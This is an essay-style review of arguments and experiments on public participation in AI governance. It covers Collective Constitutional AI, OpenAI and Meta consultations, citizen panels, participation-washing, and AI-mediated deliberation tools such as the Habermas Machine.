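Himmelreich argues against the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He denies that AI needs this kind of legitimation, and he argues that participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions. It would also consume resources, and the people who suffer most from badly designed systems tend to have the least time, money and organisation to take part. Public attention would miss some moral problems and create others. Finally, he thinks participation is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

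He still wants the public to have control, but by making the administrative and executive bodies that already act on its behalf more democratic. In the benefits case, the woman would not have to attend a workshop on AI to get accurate advice, because the legislature would decide whether officials should tell claimants about the exception, the agency would publish its instructions to the chatbot, and a claimant could appeal to someone with the power to change those instructions.

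For a public agency, this seems right. Wielinga and Buijsman, who defend democratisation, come close to agreeing. They describe Dutch municipalities where civil servants develop algorithms without any policy decision by elected politicians. They also accept that a system ordered by an elected government would not dominate citizens, though it could still oppress groups nobody had listened to. A legislature that had to approve such systems and listen to those groups first would answer most of their complaint. LaCroix similarly thinks institutions have to manage misalignment continually and let affected communities contest a system's objectives. LaCroix observes that in predictive policing, the communities most affected are the least able to get the model corrected.

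The proposal is less convincing for general chatbots because it assumes that institutions are able and willing to act. In the United States, the president obtained a page of promises from six companies, and Congress did not vote on it. Himmelreich could answer that this is a reason to repair existing institutions rather than create new ones alongside them. That is a fair answer in the long run, but the companies stay in charge while society waits for the legislature.

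Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments they consider mistaken, but acknowledge that people still disagree about what democratising AI means. This disagreement has practical consequences, because a company can run a discussion, call it democratic and remain free to ignore it. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises some proposals that would use democratic tools to lend AI legitimacy without real accountability. Such participation would be worse than the duplication Himmelreich describes, because it could make an institution with real powers seem unnecessary.

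### Norms that keep changing

Existing institutions also matter to the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, but for a different reason. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) criticises both RLHF, which treats values as preferences inside people's heads, and training models on a written constitution. Hadfield argues that human groups stay together by coordinating on shared judgments about which behaviour is acceptable. Courts and legislatures produce such judgments, and so do everyday conversations, such as one about who left the milk out in the office kitchen.

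A written constitution works only because of the institutions around it. Phrases like "due process" have to be vague to survive for centuries, so a legal system needs judges, rules of evidence and a way of resolving disagreement to decide what they mean in a new case. Training a model on a list of principles doesn't provide institutions to interpret them, and neither does adding up people's preferences.

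Hadfield would instead build systems that are *normatively competent*, able to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it allows, as a human newcomer can. Hadfield's laboratory has been testing whether AI agents do this better when they pay special attention to what others punish. The tests include "silly rules", whose content is arbitrary. No general theory of welfare would lead an agent to such a rule, so it has to learn the rule from the group. Hadfield also expects that AI systems will need digital institutions to tell them what a community's norms require.

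One advantage of this over a fixed specification is that a competent chatbot would change its advice if the legislature abolished the exception to the income limit or a court widened it. It would also follow people's actual practice, including a good deal that no one has written down.

But communities punish people for bad reasons as well as good ones. A system that learned its norms in a town where people shun women who leave violent husbands might learn to discourage women from leaving. Hadfield's account allows norms to change through argument, but a system that reliably supports the present norm could make that argument harder to win. Gabriel's worry about moral error applies here too, and it suggests that some limits, such as basic rights, should not depend on local opinion. Understanding a community's norms also does not give a system the right to make decisions for that community,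 and the company that owns the system still decides which community's norms it will learn.

### Foreigners and future people

One rule for choosing that community is the *all-affected principle*, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in it. *The All Affected Principle and Labor Rights* recommends it for global institutions and companies, where people now have little access to decisions. The principle explains what seems wrong with letting six American executives and a president settle the safety of systems that people use everywhere. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers can hurt a patient in Nairobi who has never used the model or had a vote in the United States.

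Applying the principle is much harder. Suppose a model has a billion users in five countries, and its developer must decide whether it will help people write satire about religion. The largest country has 600 million users, of whom 70% are in favour. The other four have 100 million each, of whom 60% are opposed. Overall, 58% of users are in favour, but majorities in four of the five countries are opposed. If the developer is based in one of the smaller countries and follows majority opinion there, 60 million people will have decided for a billion. Gabriel asks whether a vote on principles for AI should represent individuals or states, and the principle doesn't settle this.

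A narrower rule would give a vote only to people whom a decision coerces. Citizens could then vote on the laws that bind them, but a foreigner who uses an American chatbot by choice would have no claim to a vote. This would keep the electorate manageable but exclude the patient in Nairobi.

Many decisions, such as those about satire, don't need a worldwide electorate, because a developer can let the answer differ by country or by user. But leaving satire to each government would allow some governments to silence their critics. Gabriel cites this risk as one reason local principles of justice are not enough, and adds that AI may prove as hard to divide along national lines as the internet. Whether a model can attack computer networks is the same question in every country, so foreigners have a strong claim to be represented in decisions like that. Since no world legislature exists, their governments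 would have to negotiate for them, which would work poorly for people whose governments don't represent them.

Future people are affected too, perhaps more than anyone, and they can't take part. If each of them had a vote, the living would be a tiny minority. The decisions of the living also partly determine which people will exist. Gabriel notes that following today's preferences protects future people only as much as people today care about them, and that this concern is likely to fade with distance. He prefers to start from the idea that future people matter in their own right.

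The all-affected principle therefore works better as a rule about whose interests decision-makers must consider than about who votes. A parliament could appoint someone to speak for future people, but that person would be guessing at their wishes and would never have to answer to them. A more reliable protection is to avoid decisions that later generations can't undo, because they will know more than anyone now does about how these systems have affected them.

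## What public participation processes have asked and decided

AI companies and a few governments have asked members of the public how AI systems should behave, or how society should deal with them. Some ran online surveys, and others brought people together for whole weekends. To compare these efforts, it helps to ask who selected the participants, who set the agenda, what information the participants had, how the organisers combined their views, and whether anyone had to follow the result.

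Suppose the housing agency asks 50 people to advise on its chatbot. If it picks them from a list of satisfied claimants, they will probably be satisfied with the chatbot too. If they may choose only between the short, full and warm replies, they can't recommend hiring more advisers instead. They can't sensibly judge the full reply without knowing how often claims under the exception succeed. Somebody then has to turn 50 opinions into one recommendation, which the agency may ignore. Even if the agency gets most of this right, it could still waste everyone's time by asking the panel to decide something unimportant, such as the chatbot's name.

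### Six levels of public power

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how much power an organisation gives away. Its Democracy Levels framework is based on the standard levels for self-driving cars, which describe how control passes from the driver to the machine. In the framework, control passes from an organisation that can decide alone to a democratic process, meaning one in which participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage.

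| Level | Role of the public process | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The agency writes the chatbot's instructions alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel makes recommendations, and the agency uses what it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel writes instructions that take effect unless the agency amends or vetoes them under rules fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The agency has no veto if the instructions are lawful and feasible |
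| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding panel meets every time the agency changes the underlying model |
| L5 | Governs the process itself | Public bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

A higher level is not always better, because an organisation can bind itself to a badly made decision. Ovadya and colleagues also assess the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to commit itself, and outsiders' trust. Meta's Oversight Board shows why the level alone is not enough. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, which puts them at L4, but the board was not designed to represent the public. Its broader policy opinions are only advisory, which puts them at L1.

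The levels also don't show how important a decision is. A panel with a binding vote on the chatbot's name would be at L3, while a panel that advised the agency not to buy a chatbot would be at L1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore have each organisation state which decisions a process covers, but they deliberately don't say which ones it should cover. They do think the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when people can't easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Their examples include limits on human-AI relationships, whether AI agents may replace human workers, and big changes to models that many people depend on emotionally, as some users did on GPT-4o.

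Bachmann and colleagues would start earlier, by asking the people affected whether anyone should build a system for a particular use at all. Those people could vote yes or no, or set conditions. For software that filters job applications, they might choose which kinds of bias to measure and how much of each to tolerate, and the employer could not use the software until it met those limits. Collective decisions would then continue through the later stages of development. Since people keep finding new uses for AI systems, each use would need its own authorisation.

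Bachmann and colleagues also suggest a simple check on whether participation helps. The agency could run its chatbot once with the preferences people stated and once without them, then ask the same people which answers they prefer. If they choose the answers that ignored their stated preferences, something has gone wrong with the process. The framework is conceptual, and Bachmann and colleagues have not tested it. The check would be manageable for a benefits chatbot but much harder for a general assistant with thousands of uses.

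### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran one of the best-documented public participation exercises in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they collected principles from the public and trained a language model on them. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. The organisers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

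Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis doesn't require people to discuss anything with each other, so participants relied mostly on what they already knew about the subject or read in other people's statements.

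The organisers had more control over the agenda than this open format suggests. They told participants that the result would be rules for a chatbot's behaviour, and they supplied 21 example statements because people in earlier trials had been confused and made proposals outside the scope of the exercise. They then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275 statements. This was a sensible way to get usable training material, but if a participant had written that schools should do without chatbots, the organisers would presumably have removed the statement as irrelevant.

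To combine the votes, the organisers used software that sorted participants into groups with similar opinions. There were two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the agreement rate in one group multiplied by the agreement rate in the other:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B}, s)$$

The cut-off turned out to be 0.723. A statement with 86% agreement in each group would score 0.74 and be included. A statement with 95% agreement in the larger group but only 50% in the smaller one would score 0.475 and be excluded, even though about 79% of all participants agreed with it.

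*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats this process as more democratic than leaving the principles to a company, but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. That warning needs some qualification, because a statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3% of each group to be included, much more than a majority. But the formula protects only minorities that vote alike often enough for the software to recognise them as a group. People who rely on housing benefit, for example, might be scattered across both groups, and could then lose every vote that mattered to them without lowering any score by much.

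Anthropic's existing constitution also influenced the result. It contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the public's 95 most widely supported ideas. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and the needs of people with disabilities, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid.

The organisers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Public input did not make this model less capable. The public's model scored 72.3% on a general knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the other. It showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and people who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful and harmless. None of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution.

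Participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, opinion was about as divided as a vote of 87.5% to 12.5%. Some of this agreement probably comes from voting on one principle at a time, since few people object to honesty or kindness. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants what a model should do when its principles conflict, and left those trade-offs to the model.

Ovadya and colleagues rate the exercise as arguably L1. Anthropic trained a research model on the public's constitution and later used one clause from it to train a released model. If the company had decided beforehand how it would edit and accept the public's principles, the process could have reached L2.

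### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design and test democratic processes for AI. It said from the start that the results would not be binding for the time being. Some of the questions it suggested were close to the question of what a chatbot is for, such as when an assistant should offer emotional support or give medical, financial or legal advice. The teams mainly produced prototypes, and OpenAI set up a small internal group to continue the work.

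By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules for them. That August, OpenAI reported that respondents to its collective alignment survey largely agreed with its Model Spec, and that it had changed the Spec in response to some of their disagreements. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the company turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

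OpenAI had good reasons to keep the final decision, because a survey can produce proposals that are contradictory or impossible to train. But OpenAI also chose the participants, wrote the questions and judged which objections were sound, so this process is also L1 by Ovadya and colleagues' definitions. The broad agreement is useful evidence that the Spec does not offend most people. It is weaker evidence that they would have chosen the same rules, since people's responses to a company's document reveal little about what they would have proposed themselves.

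OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such exercises as a way to keep humanity in control of "how AI is used and how AI behavior is shaped", but the 2025 survey covered only behaviour.

### Meta's forum, and a vote with a quorum

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered a survey, read briefing material, discussed it online in small groups, put questions to experts and answered the survey again. This format measures what people think after they have had a chance to learn about the subject, which is usually more useful than surveying them without preparation.

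The forum covered how chatbots should give guidance and how far they should behave like people. The second topic bears on what a chatbot is for, because someone who wants a companion needs something different from someone who wants a search engine. Meta intended the participants to be representative, but it treated their views as information for its own policies and products, so Ovadya and colleagues put the forum at L1.

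Meta had once let Facebook users vote on changes to the site's policies, and the result was binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and roughly 88% of them opposed changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1%, and the company went ahead. A quorum stops a tiny organised group from deciding for everyone, but Facebook's required about 300 million voters, more than have ever voted in a national election outside India.

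Random selection avoids the need for such a turnout, since 1,000 people can represent a much larger population reasonably well. It works less well if only people with spare time and an interest in technology accept the invitation. Organisers can correct for age or region, but not easily for how much people care about the subject.

### Broader questions from governments

Governments have put broader questions to citizens. In early 2024, while holding the presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium invited 60 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends discussing how Europe should deal with AI. The panel could consider where AI should be used and what that would mean for work, education and public services. Its recommendations were advisory, so the Belgian government could pass them on without promising any action.

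Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked a narrower question about adaptation. In March 2024, it texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to recruit people for an online assembly on AI and the reliability of information. The 447 participants discussed what platforms and the government should do about problems such as fraudulent advertisements with faked celebrity endorsements. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify who their advertisers are. Online fraud was already a major political issue in Taiwan, so it is hard to tell how much the assembly contributed to the law.

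| Process | Participants | What it asked, and which larger questions it reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | How a chatbot should behave; one example statement, about marginalised communities, raised the question of whom it should serve | A research model, and one clause in a released model |
| OpenAI's grants, from 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | Mostly behaviour, with some suggested questions about what assistants should be used for | Prototypes |
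| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Over 1,000 people worldwide | How models should behave | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should advise people and how human they should seem, which touches on purpose | Advice to Meta |
| Belgium's panel, 2024 | 60 residents | Where Europe should use AI and how it should adapt | Advice to governments |
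| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 447 residents | How platforms and the law should adapt to AI-assisted deception | Advice, followed by a law |

The companies mostly asked how a model should behave, and sometimes came close to asking whom it should serve or what it is for. None asked whether society should adapt to their products. A charitable explanation is that they asked about things they could change, since OpenAI can rewrite its Model Spec but cannot reorganise a school's exams. Still, a company can decide not to sell a product to schools, and none of these exercises let participants vote on such a decision. The clear exceptions came from governments, which have much less control over how a particular model behaves.

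### Eighty participatory AI projects

Six well-known cases can't show what usually happens. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers that used participatory methods to design AI systems. The projects were in fields including education, health care and public services, so most were more like the housing benefit chatbot than a general assistant.

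All 80 projects let participants help with the user interface, for example by deciding how the system should explain its outputs. Only eight involved them to help shape the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them comment on the underlying model, such as what information it should use or what it should optimise. None of the projects let participants decide against using AI.

That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because a search for papers on AI design will miss the cases in which participants had the most power. If a school consulted parents about an AI grading system and they persuaded it to hire another teacher instead, nobody would publish the case as a paper on participatory AI. But the interviews that Delgado and colleagues held with 12 of the researchers also support that result. Often, an organisation had already decided to use AI, and only how to use it was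 open to discussion.

Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In 68, participation mainly meant collecting people's preferences or values through surveys, interviews, role-play and similar methods, and 57 of those did so only once. Three projects involved community members from beginning to end. None of the 80 asked participants early on what part they wanted to play.

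The researchers usually wanted to do more. They told Delgado and colleagues that they were limited by short grants, company targets, publication deadlines and participants' other commitments. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Another had first recruited people who were easy to reach and regretted leaving out the people the project was meant to benefit.

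Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Elmqvist and colleagues report that Corbett and colleagues compared participatory AI research with this ladder and found that most of the work informed or consulted people, while little of it shared control with them.

Cost explains part of this. Elmqvist and colleagues note that training a large general model can cost more than a billion dollars, and they doubt that any community-based process can overcome that barrier. They see more room for participation in the systems that people build on top of these models. The agency's claimants could help decide what the benefits chatbot tells people, even though they couldn't realistically help train the underlying model. Participation can also extend beyond a single workplace. One project produced translation systems for more than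 30 African languages with the help of contributors who had no formal research training.

### Participation-washing

Critics use the term *participation-washing* for exercises that give an organisation the appearance of public support without giving the public much power. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) applies it to projects that are poorly run, that are wrongly labelled participatory, or that use participants' voices to reach a predetermined conclusion. The paper quotes a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" through "I", "you" and "we", then ends with "they profit".

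They also give the older and uglier example of British colonial administrators in the 1920s, who ruled through local chiefs and customs so that local people appeared to take part in government while the empire kept control. Arnstein's objection that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" applies here as well, because the people in charge can say they listened to everyone and then do what they had always intended.

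Counting participants doesn't help much in judging such claims. Birhane and colleagues mention ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures for training image recognition systems. Its organisers relied on more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to help sort the pictures, but those workers didn't govern the project.

Organisers have a reasonable defence. Ovadya and colleagues, several of whom work on public consultations, think that organisations need practice and that taking on too much at once can backfire. They would compare each exercise with the status quo instead of with a perfect democracy. By that standard, Anthropic's exercise was an improvement, because the public normally has no say in an AI model's constitution. Huang and colleagues also published the anonymised votes and the code they used, which an organisation that only wanted good publicity would have had little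 reason to do. They did this so that anyone who distrusts their choices can examine them or try others.

This defence is strongest if small exercises lead to larger ones. Anthropic asked the public for principles in 2023, and OpenAI surveyed a more international sample in 2025. The later participants had no more power than the earlier ones, because both companies kept full control over what to do with the answers. Companies that consider consultation a first step could say what the next step is and when they expect to take it.

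The argument that a little participation is better than none also holds only if that participation doesn't replace something better. Birhane and colleagues share the worry that organisations will treat participatory exercises as a substitute for democratic government and regulation.

### AI as mediator

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that in-person assemblies often have room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) summarises a broader difficulty described by the political scientist James Fishkin, that a democratic process can usually achieve only two of three things: political equality, mass participation and thoughtful discussion. An election gives up thoughtful discussion, while a citizens' assembly gives up mass participation. Some researchers hope that AI can help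 achieve all three.

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write their opinion on an issue. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might support, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statements. Members criticise them, and the language model uses the criticisms to write revised statements.

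More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and Ravi and colleagues report that they often rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and more impartial. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. People might use such a tool to discuss whom AI should serve, what it should do or whether to adapt to it, but the groups in these experiments discussed only issues in British politics.

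Like the AI systems it might help to govern, the Habermas Machine was trained to write text that people approve of, which is a problem because a statement can win approval by being vague. Participants can object to a vague statement in the next round, but only if they notice what is missing.

In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) argues that most online platforms and AI tools of this kind offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools", because participants write very briefly and hardly interact. He doesn't oppose AI assistance as such, since he is a research director of a project that uses language models to translate, summarise and moderate citizens' discussions. He observes that researchers know fairly well how to judge a translation, but much less about how to judge a summary of a political debate. A mistranslated sentence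 is usually easy to identify, but people who never read the original contributions won't know if a summary leaves out a minority's main argument.

Ravi and colleagues cite similar worries about using language models with Polis, including bias, misrepresentation and too much power for whoever interprets the public's contributions. These worries are greatest when an AI company consults the public about its own products. If the company uses its own model to summarise people's complaints about that model, outsiders need to see the original complaints.

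Predictions can also begin to replace people. In Ravi and colleagues' own system, Agora, users write a policy and see how much support it would probably get from 90 people whom an AI interviewed. A language model predicts each person's position from their interview. In a study of only 44 students, those who could also hear recordings of these people explaining their views reported better understanding of other perspectives, and their proposals acknowledged more points of view. Agora is meant as practice for civic life and would be a poor substitute for a vote, since its predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions only 82% of the time.

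### Whether losers accept the result

Any process that makes real decisions will disappoint some participants. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the outcome anyway *losers' consent*. Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI tools could increase it in an experiment with 181 paid online workers in the United States. The participants voted on raising the minimum wage to $30 an hour, considering race and gender in hiring, and favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones. The researchers then told every participant that the decision had gone against them.

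About half the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw an interactive display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. Some participants got both, some got one and some got neither.

Among people who had not done the interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was made by 0.77, which are large effects for a short online exercise. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decision was about half as large and less certain. Hardly anyone changed their mind about the policies themselves, which suggests that people can accept a decision they still think is wrong.

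The interview made people feel more heard, but the display then had much less effect on their trust, raising it by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had invested more in the process reacted worse to losing. If that is right, an agency that spends an hour listening to each claimant and then rejects their advice may annoy them more than one that never asked. One participant, who had been interviewed but had not seen the display, judged the process entirely by its results: "When it went my way... they must have listened."

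All these figures come from a simulation in which nobody's wages or job prospects depended on the outcome. No majority had made the decisions, either. To make every participant lose, the researchers chose which people appeared in the display so that the crowd always seemed to disagree with the participant. This was a legitimate experimental technique, but it means the display increased trust in a result the researchers had arranged.

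Some participants suspected this. One who had seen no display called the process rigged. Others who had seen it wondered whether the percentages were real, and one of them decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing a recording of their own voice. The profiles were genuine, but it was reasonable to suspect the percentages. To check whether such a display is misleading, an independent reviewer would need to see the complete votes and the rules for choosing whose voices people heard.
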